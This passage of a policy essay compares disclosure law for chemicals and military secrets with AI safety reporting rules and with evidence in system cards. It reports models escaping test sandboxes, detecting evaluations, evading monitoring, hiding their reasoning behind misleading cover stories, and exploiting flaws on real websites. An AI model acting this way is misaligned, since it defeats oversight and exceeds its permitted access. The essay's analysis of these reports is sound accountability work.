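- From then until 30 September 1978, the law explicitly promised to protect trade secrets. Disclosure could be a taking, and the government might have to pay for it.
- From 1 October 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA could publish its safety data. If it submitted them anyway to get a registration, it had accepted the terms.

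Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the first period. A general criminal statute already forbade officials to reveal trade secrets without authority, so she found it hard to imagine that any applicant had not expected secrecy.

The Court left Congress to decide how much disclosure was best, but it rejected the idea that publication served no purpose, observing that disclosure "can provide an effective check on the decisionmaking processes of EPA". Disclosure also lets people work out risks peculiar to their own use of a product, which a regulator thinking about the typical user may overlook.

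The 1978 law dealt with copying separately. For ten years, competitors could not use a company's data on a new active ingredient to register their own products without that company's permission. For 15 years, they had to offer compensation for using most other data. A competitor could therefore read a safety study without getting its full commercial benefit, since it still needed the EPA's approval to sell anything. This solution would be hard to apply to AI, because a rival that reads about a better training method can use it without a regulator's approval.

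*Monsanto* gives legislators a reason to set the terms of disclosure before companies submit evidence. A government that promises secrecy and later publishes trade secrets may have to compensate their owners. If it announces in advance that safety data will be public, a company that submits data in return for a licence has little basis for claiming compensation.

The law is less clear when the company gets nothing in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes, holding that it took the manufacturers' trade secrets without compensation. AI developers generally need no licence to release a model in the United States, so a law that made them publish trade secrets might be challenged in court on the same ground. Exempting trade secrets avoids that challenge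 but gives the public less information.

### Studies that a chemical company cannot keep secret

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals. Its section on confidential information protects trade secrets and other confidential business information that companies give to the EPA. That protection does not extend to health and safety studies of a chemical that is on the market, or that the Act requires a company to test or to notify the agency about. Even in those studies, information stays protected if it reveals how a company makes or processes a chemical or, for a mixture, the proportion of each ingredient.

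The open category is broad, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines health and safety data to include any study of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, together with its "underlying data". Decision-makers withhold the underlying evidence more often than the other four layers of a justification, but here Congress opened it for a whole class of products.

To keep anything else secret, a company must claim secrecy when it submits the information. It must state that it has taken reasonable steps to protect the information and that no other federal law requires disclosure. It must also have reasonable grounds to believe that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position and that rivals could not readily discover the information by taking the product apart. For many kinds of information, the company must support its claim with evidence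 that one of its officials certifies as true. Some routine secrets, such as customer lists and production volumes, need no such support.

The EPA must review, within 90 days, almost every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need supporting evidence. Protection lasts ten years, after which the company must show that it still needs it. If the EPA fails to decide on a claim in time, the claim stands, which favours the company.

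The EPA must disclose even a valid trade secret if disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk, and it may not take the cost into account. If the agency bans a chemical, it presumes that secrecy about the chemical should end. Some people can also see secrets that the public cannot. A doctor whose patient may have been exposed to a chemical can learn what it is by explaining the need and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, the doctor gets the information first and does the paperwork later. Congressional committees can see everything on written request.

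Lawyers have argued for years about whether a company may hide the name of the chemical in a safety study. Suppose a study finds that a solvent causes liver tumours in rats. If the company can black out the solvent's name, readers learn that something on the market causes tumours, but they cannot avoid it and other scientists cannot repeat the test. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group, argued that the statute allows a company to withhold information from a study only if it reveals a process or the proportions of a mixture. Earthjustice accused the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, of replacing the statute's plain words with a test that weighs competing interests.

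The lawyer Duvall (2018) argued instead that Congress meant the statute to open the studies as a whole but protect the trade secrets inside them, including chemical identities. He pointed out that the statute was one of six laws on disclosing chemical hazards that Congress passed between 1972 and 1986, and that the other five all protect confidential identities.

Earthjustice's reading fits the wording better. Congress rewrote the section in 2016, and it now mentions formulas and molecular structures, but only those that disclose a process. A name that reveals nothing to a competitor about manufacturing falls outside the exception. But a skilled chemist can sometimes work out from a structure how a company made the substance, so the same name can be both a warning and a trade secret. This is rare enough in chemistry that the general rule still holds.

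### The glyphosate rulings

EU institutions normally weigh a company's commercial interests against the public interest in disclosure. But a 2006 regulation that applies the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, makes an exception for information that "relates to emissions into the environment". The law presumes that the public interest in disclosing this information prevails, so institutions cannot withhold it on commercial grounds. The presumption does not apply to information about investigations.

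The EU General Court's *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019) concerned two studies of glyphosate, one of the most widely used weedkillers in Europe. Laboratories had given pregnant rabbits high doses and looked for harm to the mothers and their young. Regulators took the highest dose that caused no observable harm, 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and divided it by a safety factor of 100. They thus set the safe daily intake for people at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person.

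In April 2014 Anthony Tweedale asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for both studies. EFSA refused because it thought that disclosure would reveal the owners' know-how and that the public already had enough information from a published assessment report. In 2017, while the case was in court, EFSA released the raw data and findings but continued to withhold the methods, the protocols and the laboratories' certificates of good practice. Without those documents, readers could check the calculations but could hardly judge whether the laboratories had done the experiments properly.

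Four members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala, brought a second case seeking the methods and results of 12 studies on cancer. They had good reason to want this information, because two official bodies had disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer. According to the court's press release on the two cases, republished by the European Ombudsman (2019), in March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer found glyphosate potentially carcinogenic, but in November EFSA's review found that it was unlikely to cause cancer in humans.

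The court annulled both of EFSA's refusals on 7 March 2019. In *Tweedale*, it said that people must be able to check whether the authorities assessed emissions correctly and to understand the emissions' possible effects. The presumption therefore covers studies of a chemical's effects as well as records of how much farmers spray. Glyphosate's emissions are not hypothetical, because it is made to be sprayed into the environment.

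The presumption does not cover information merely because it has some link to emissions, since businesses would then have almost no secrets left. According to the *Hautala* judgment, reproduced by the legal database BAILII, the presumption also excludes tests of the effects of using far more of a product than anyone would use in practice. EFSA tried to rely on this exclusion because the rats and mice in the cancer studies had received much higher doses than people do. The court replied that a study's purpose matters more than its laboratory conditions. These studies were meant to find out whether a chemical that people actually encounter could give them cancer.

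AI developers could argue for secrecy much as EFSA did. They often test a model with its safeguards switched off, and could say that the results do not describe the product customers use. Under the court's reasoning, this argument would be weak if the test was meant to find out how dangerous the model could become in realistic use.

The court also rejected EFSA's claim that outsiders could check its work using documents it had already published. If a class of evidence is open by law, the holder cannot withhold it by offering a summary that it considers good enough.

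But the rulings came almost five years after Tweedale's request, and the EU had already renewed its approval of glyphosate in December 2017. The EU has since changed its procedure for food safety, including pesticides. Since March 2021, EFSA has published companies' studies without waiting for a request, except for the parts it accepts as confidential.

### When the evidence is military

The US Supreme Court was much less demanding when the secret belonged to the armed forces. *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) concerned 48 ammunition stores that the Navy had built at West Loch, Oahu, and that could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy refused to confirm or deny that it would keep any there. Local groups argued that American environmental law required the Navy to publish an impact statement covering the danger of a nuclear accident.

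An appeals court had suggested that the Navy publish a hypothetical statement about the effects of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch, without admitting that it planned to do so. The Supreme Court rejected this compromise, ruling that the duty to publish was subject to the exemptions in the freedom of information law, including the one for classified information. If the Navy did propose to store nuclear weapons there, it had to assess the consequences internally, but it could keep the assessment secret. Since the public could not learn whether there was such a proposal, the Court said that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny in this case".

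The Navy therefore still had a duty to consider the danger, but the people of Oahu could not find out whether it had done so. Justice Harry Blackmun stressed in a separate opinion that the Navy should publish any part of an assessment that it could separate from the secrets. The appeals court's idea of a hypothetical statement deserved more credit than it got. The Supreme Court rejected it mainly because no statute required one. If the Navy published such a statement for every facility capable of storing nuclear weapons, an enemy could not learn from the statements where the weapons were. A Glomar response protects a secret in the same way, but people living near the base would have learned much more from the hypothetical statement.

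### What the AI rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a military project could fall outside this law as well. Most of the duties apply to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million.

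These developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to dangerous capabilities. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The state's public records law does not apply to the summaries or the incident reports. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly account of incidents, using only anonymized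 and aggregated information. If a company uses a powerful model for its own research and never releases it, as Anthropic was doing with some of its models in 2026, California's officials may receive regular summaries of the danger that residents have no right to see.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact a document the law requires it to publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the character of the redaction and its justification, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic explained its redactions for METR's November assessment less fully than it would have had to in a document required by SB 53.

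This duty is valuable and provides some of the second-order publicity that Thompson wanted, but its reach depends on what counts as a redaction. Since the law requires summaries, a developer can omit an unfavorable result without leaving a visible redaction to explain. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An omission might break that rule, but someone would first have to discover it.

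SB 53 is also much weaker than chemicals law on trade secrets. It lets companies redact test results about danger as trade secrets. No official has to review the redactions, and they never expire. The state's attorney general can sue, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have required developers to give the attorney general their safety protocols on request, with only the redactions that federal law required, and to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely adopts California's approach to publication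 and redaction. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois legislators have considered going further by requiring annual outside audits, which would give someone other than the developer a reason to read the full documents.

Companies can choose to sign the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that may pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. They must publish summaries of these documents, but only as far as is necessary to assess or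 reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything from the summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require them to explain the removals to readers.

The oldest and loosest of these rules comes from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to be open about how they applied them. They made an exception for information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share more detailed information with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Each company decides for itself what counts as disproportionate or appropriate.

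| Rule | What the public gets | What only officials get | Grounds for leaving things out | Must the company explain? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Attorney general can sue; no routine review of redactions |
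| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours, among other filings | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | New state office; attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Framework and model reports, almost unredacted | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information | No | EU's AI Office |
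| Seoul commitments | Information on how the company keeps its promises | More detail for trusted bodies, "as appropriate" | Increased risk; disproportionate loss of commercial secrets | No | Nobody has a right to |

California and the EU have complementary weaknesses. In California, readers should learn why a passage is missing, but no official routinely sees the missing text. In the EU, the AI Office sees nearly everything, but citizens may not learn what the company removed from the public version or why. A legislature could combine both strengths by requiring companies to give the regulator the full text and justify every omission to the public. The regulator could then check whether the justifications were true.

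These laws may also be hard to tighten later. California has told developers that it will not make certain reports public. *Monsanto* suggests that if the state later published trade secrets from reports it had already received, it might have to compensate the companies. That is a reason to write a broader right of access into the law now, while the state has few reports on file.

### Why AI test results are harder to classify

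Chemicals law can specify a class of evidence that companies may not keep secret because a substance's effects can usually be disclosed without revealing how to make it. Publishing the finding that a solvent causes tumours in rats warns the public without showing a rival how to manufacture the solvent. Disclosure still carries some risk, since an exact lethal dose could help a poisoner, but most studies help far more people to avoid a chemical than to misuse it.

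An AI test result may be harder to separate into hazard data and trade secrets. Suppose a developer finds that "After two weeks of extra training with our new method, the model gave correct instructions for nine of the 12 steps in making a certain virus, and failed at steps 3, 7 and 10." This is hazard data because it shows that the model is close to being able to help someone cause a pandemic. But an attacker could also learn from it which steps to look up elsewhere, and a competitor could learn that the new training method works. If the law required disclosure of all hazard data, attackers would get this guidance along with the public warning, but protecting every trade secret could keep the warning from the public.

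The distinction in chemicals law between effects and manufacture would help with only part of this problem. The training method belongs with manufacture, so the developer could withhold it. But the list of failed steps describes what the model does, which is the kind of information the Toxic Substances Control Act is meant to make public. AI law therefore needs a further exception for information that would help an attacker. That exception is easy to abuse because outsiders cannot tell how much a passage would help without reading it.

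*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests a way of balancing these interests. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders in California and at the Carnegie Endowment to prepare the report. It does not endorse any particular law, but SB 53 mentions the group's principles with approval.

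The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would have to publish information about their systems to clear standards and independent parties would check their safety claims. It recommends more openness about the data companies acquire, their safety and security practices, their tests before release and the effects of their models afterwards. Outside evaluators and whistleblowers would have legal protection, so that the public does not depend only on what companies choose to publish. A system for reporting harm would gather evidence once people were using the models. The report cites experience with consumer products and the energy industry in support of independent checks.

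This is a sensible way to handle mixed evidence, because an evaluator can read the sentence about the virus in full without showing it to attackers or competitors. But none of the report's eight principles lists any information that a developer may never keep secret. Without such a minimum, the public may have to trust the checkers for almost everything, and a developer can negotiate over the disclosure of each fact.

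A legislature could set the minimum by dividing the result more finely than chemicals law does. The general finding in the sentence about the virus, that the model can carry out most of the steps in making a dangerous virus, would be fairly safe to publish. A law could exclude from trade secret protection such findings, whether the model crossed the developer's threshold, how certain the developer is, and which safeguards it relies on. The failed steps and the training method could stay secret if an official had read them and agreed with the reasons.

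The other provisions in the Toxic Substances Control Act would need less adjustment. A company officer could certify each claim of secrecy, a regulator could review a sample of the claims, and the law could override a valid claim when people were in serious danger. The ten-year limit would have to be much shorter for most training methods, which probably lose their commercial value within a year or two because a rival may be only months behind. A claim to protect them could lapse then unless the developer showed that secrecy still mattered. Instructions for making a virus may stay dangerous for decades, so attack information would need a separate, longer limit.

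## How AI safety judgments rest on unpublished evidence

Most of what the public knows about the dangers of frontier models comes from documents that developers write about their own products. The most common is the *system card*, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, contains three judgments relevant to catastrophic risk. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Outside experts can check some of the evidence for each judgment, but how much they can check varies.

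### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two levels to rate how much a model can help people make chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can help them make known weapons, and a model at CB-2 can help them make new ones. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 at CB-1, mainly because it differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Readers have to consult Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, to learn more about those weaknesses.

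Comparing each model with the last is a sensible shortcut, but small increases add up. If five successive models were each 10 per cent more capable than the one before, no single increase would look large, yet the fifth model would be 61 per cent more capable than the model that preceded the first.

In November, Anthropic published more detailed numbers in its card for Mythos 5.2. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, people used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, presumably as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,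 and Anthropic found that the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of minor variations.

An expert can learn a good deal from these figures, and an attacker almost nothing. The figures are partly guesses, since participants and graders had to imagine working without the model. A bigger problem is that readers do not know what result would have counted as failing. The blogger agreed with Anthropic's verdict but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, readers cannot tell whether 15 days saved is reassuring or alarming, and they have only Anthropic's word that 3 out of 10 is low enough.

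An expert who wants to repeat the exercise needs access to Mythos 5.2. The more widely available version of the model, Fable 5.2, has filters that block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An outsider can therefore use Fable to test the filters but not the ability behind them. Organisations can apply to use Mythos, but Anthropic runs the programme that verifies them.

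### The speed-up of AI research

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". According to thezvi, Anthropic's estimate at the time was a speed-up of at least 1.5×. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7×. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

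METR's figure does not contradict Anthropic's sentence, which covers only acceleration "attributable" to AI. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. A factor of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI by itself would account for a factor of about 1.7. But METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the top of that range, AI by itself would account for a factor of 2.6, well above Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's sentence also requires the acceleration to be "sustained", and a speed-up only a few months old may not qualify.

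Part of this uncertainty would remain even if Anthropic published everything. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Some of the internal evidence is also poor. In informal polls, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with the newest model, and METR gave those answers very little weight.

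An outside expert who estimates the trend by running benchmarks on Anthropic's released models will probably get too low a figure. METR's estimate was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, observed that the acceleration is visible only when these internal models are counted. Secrecy here makes the public evidence misleading as well as incomplete, because including the missing models would raise the estimate.

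Four days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for AI research. The blogger thezvi rejected this judgment, though he accepted the ones on biology and misalignment. METR's estimate was for the internal Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the slightly older Model 3. Anthropic could therefore be right about the model it released even if its own research, which uses a better model, had already crossed the threshold. thezvi thought the two models were too close in ability for Anthropic to be confident. METR's wide range supports his doubt but does not show that the threshold had been crossed.

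### Misalignment

In the September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic referred readers to its August risk report for its judgment on misalignment. The main argument in that report is about two other models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Part of the case for Opus 5.5 is therefore in a redacted document about its predecessors.

In the August report, Anthropic claimed that a model was "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected its behaviour generally, and that if it did, its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1 per cent and 70 per cent gets a 0.3 per cent chance that the flaw exists and the safeguards would fail. Another reader might take them to mean 10 per cent and 50 per cent, which gives 5 per cent, about 17 times as much. Neither figure is the chance of a catastrophe, because a misaligned model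 might never attempt one. But both readings are fair, and replacing the words with numbers would not help an attacker or a rival.

Anthropic gave four grounds for "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Outsiders can study the earlier models that Anthropic released, but they cannot inspect the training or test Model 2. METR's October review of this argument is of limited help. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from the internal version of the risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge the reasoning, but mostly had to rely on Anthropic's description of the underlying evidence.

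Some of the test results look excellent. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security.

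The newer models may behave better, or they may just be more able to notice a test. Mythos 5.2 and its twin voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admitted that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Publishing every transcript would not settle which explanation is right, since Anthropic's staff have the transcripts and face the same difficulty.

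Anthropic has disclosed several weaknesses. In the Opus 5.5 card, it reported that the model, tested without its usual extra safeguards, refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company also warned investors, in the filing for its share sale, that its monitoring did not cover every internal deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour. The claim that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe relies partly on that monitoring. A company that discloses such weaknesses is less likely to be hiding all its bad findings, but it may still be hiding the worst ones.

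Readers can find the most obvious gap without secret evidence. The August report rates four kinds of threat, but not offensive hacking. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out that hacking has no chapter, no formal rating and no threshold in Anthropic's policy, even though it seems to account for more of the changes in the report than anything else. Anthropic does test its models' hacking abilities and publishes results in its system cards, but there is no threshold for those results to cross.

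### OpenAI's claim about Astra

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its GPT-6 Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its preparedness framework, the company's equivalent of Anthropic's policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. It said it would still release the model broadly but would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

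Anthropic argued that its model was not capable enough to reach the threshold, while OpenAI argued that its model had reached it but that restrictions would contain the danger. Anthropic's argument depends on evidence about what the model can do, and OpenAI's on evidence that the restrictions work. Evidence about restrictions is harder to publish because a detailed account of them can help people get round them, but outsiders can test them more easily. Anyone with access to the public version of Astra can try to make it do what OpenAI says it will refuse to do, and a single serious success would count against the company. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, since a determined criminal may be more skilled or have more time.

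OpenAI's admission went against its interest in releasing the product, but it also advertised Astra's abilities while the company was preparing to sell shares. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) adds that Astra is better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. This weakens any assurance based on monitoring, and outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's confidence depends on monitoring.

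OpenAI was also changing its rule while applying it. In August it said it was rewriting the preparedness framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical. That is a good reason for a rewrite, but anyone judging whether the release followed the rule needs to know which version was in force, what changed and why.

### What the surveys measured

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the more open developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria and included the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that others could dispute them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18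 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, which is the most important result for public justification. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition, so a reader cannot tell whether the company has a private limit on risk or none. Some companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues thought could let standards fall across the industry. Only three of the 12 companies committed to keep disclosing their risk assessments publicly.

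The scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague policy could score lower than a careless one with a well-written policy. The survey also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and it came before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Its findings are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can hold companies to than of how safe the companies are.

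The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute updated in summer 2026, is broader. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe had 33 indicators in six areas and covered companies' practices as well as their policies. But an index can only reflect what companies publish or tell its compilers, so a developer that tests thoroughly and discloses nothing may look the same as one that does not test.

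The research firm SemiAnalysis found that of 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers, 31, or about 3.6 per cent, came with safety results for that specific model. The figure probably makes the practice look somewhat worse than it is, because many releases may be minor variants of a model the developer had already tested. A fair comparison would also need the same count for American companies. Even so, the figure suggests that outsiders had no published safety results to question for most of these models.

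Secrecy about results does less harm when the model is public. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run tests the developer has not reported. An expert may learn more about a model this way than she could about a closed model from a long system card. But if she finds a serious danger, the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

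### Models that never leave the company

When a developer keeps a model for its own staff, outsiders cannot test it and may not know it exists. Anthropic revealed Model 2 in its August risk report. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions" of models it does not intend to release.

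In Gutmann and Thompson's terms, the August report turned Model 2 from a deep secret into a shallow one, and METR's assessment did the same for Model 2's successors. The Indian Express reported that Model 4 finished training in September or October, and readers of the assessment learned of it on 5 November. The delay was short, but it depended on Anthropic's decision to give METR access. A company that did not give such access could use a more dangerous model for much longer before the public heard of it.

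An AI model can do harm without being released. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Internal models can also speed up work on their successors, or slip flaws into the code and research they produce. People outside the company share these risks but get no product in return.

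In that article, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the staff monitoring them a misleading cover story. Some thought that engineers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

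This is better evidence than rumour, because the sources are numerous and some had direct knowledge. It is still hard to weigh, because readers do not know who the sources are, how many colleagues disagree with them or which test results alarmed them. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The article therefore shows that serious disagreement exists inside the companies, but not which side is right. A company could easily disclose much more about that disagreement, for example by publishing the results of an anonymous staff survey on whether a model is safe enough to use.

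In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that staff hold these views. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. If Anthropic is right, the duty to justify a risk also begins in training, because the public is exposed to the risk before any product exists.

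Some people in the industry would like companies to keep their strongest models internal and give the public products built with the help of those models. This would keep dangerous abilities away from most criminals. But outsiders could no longer test the models themselves, which is the only kind of check they can make without permission. The companies would then hold nearly all the evidence about the most dangerous systems, and a rule that required a report at each release would seldom apply.

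### Tests that governments do not publish

Governments could supply some of the evidence that companies withhold, but they have also kept some of their own tests secret. In August 2025, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had never published a study of an October 2024 red-teaming exercise, in which researchers deliberately tried to make AI systems misbehave. Over two days, the teams found 139 new ways to do so, along with shortcomings in the government's guidance for testing AI. According to Knight's sources, officials withheld the study for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

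If those sources are right, the study was merely unpublished evidence. A few of the 139 methods might have helped attackers, but officials could have removed them. Other testers most needed to know about the faults in the guidance, because anyone who relied on it would have repeated them.

The White House has also not published its August 2026 framework for testing models. CAISI's good reason for keeping its programming test private does not justify keeping a whole framework secret. The rule, as distinct from the evidence, includes which dangers officials test for, what result counts as a failure and what happens afterwards. If the rule is secret, a government test reassures people only as far as they already trust the government.

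### What critics ask developers to publish

Critics seldom ask developers to publish everything. Most of their requests concern the basis on which a company reached its judgment:

- the test result that would have crossed the threshold, as thezvi asked about biology
- the highest risk the company will accept, with measurable signs that a model is approaching it and the safeguards that must then be in place, as Stelling and colleagues recommend
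- a log of every change to the policy, with reasons, so that readers can tell an improvement from a retreat
- the models and the period that a set of tests covered, which Representative Casar asked Anthropic for
- a general description of any incident that the company has redacted in full, which Anthropic's own model suggested in its critique of the August report

When Amodei explained the delay in training Anthropic's next model, he wrote that the public was entitled to know the company's thinking, actions and policy recommendations, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. He did not include the evidence. Developers' main reasons for withholding such evidence are that competitors could copy it, criminals could misuse it, and attackers could use it to evade safeguards.

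McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's assessment but accepted that they made its work harder to check, ETV Bharat reported. He worried about giving rivals a roadmap, which is a good reason to hide what caused the speed-up but a weak one for hiding its size. Anthropic had already published a factor of 1.7 in the Haiku card, and it let METR publish 1.9 with a wide margin of error. The private version of the August report included a similar estimate and Anthropic's doubts about it, and it is hard to see why either had to be left out of the public version.

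Anthropic could also have labelled more of what it removed. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected, but the table shows that this difficulty does not affect every redaction. Anthropic has redacted far less on other occasions. For example, the public version of its February report omitted five passages that METR had been able to read.

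The record gives the misuse reply more support. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers could still find out what the model had done, and the agencies learned that they had been affected.

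That is roughly what a narrow redaction should look like, but readers who don't know which organisations were involved can't ask them whether they agree with Anthropic that the cases had minimal real-world impact. The danger to the organisations shrinks once they have repaired the flaws, so Anthropic could name them later if they consented. In biology, the figures for Mythos 5.2 show that a developer can publish scores, the time a model saves and the mistakes it makes without printing a recipe, so the fear of misuse justifies withholding details but not results.

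The risk that people will use published evidence to evade safeguards is a good reason to delay publication, and occasionally a good reason for lasting secrecy. While Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms, announcing this would have let every contractor know that the filters would not block their requests. Anthropic announced it once the filters were back on, when doing so no longer caused that harm. Some weaknesses cannot be fixed quickly, such as a *jailbreak* (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) that works on many models. A developer can still report how many serious jailbreaks its testers found without publishing the wording.

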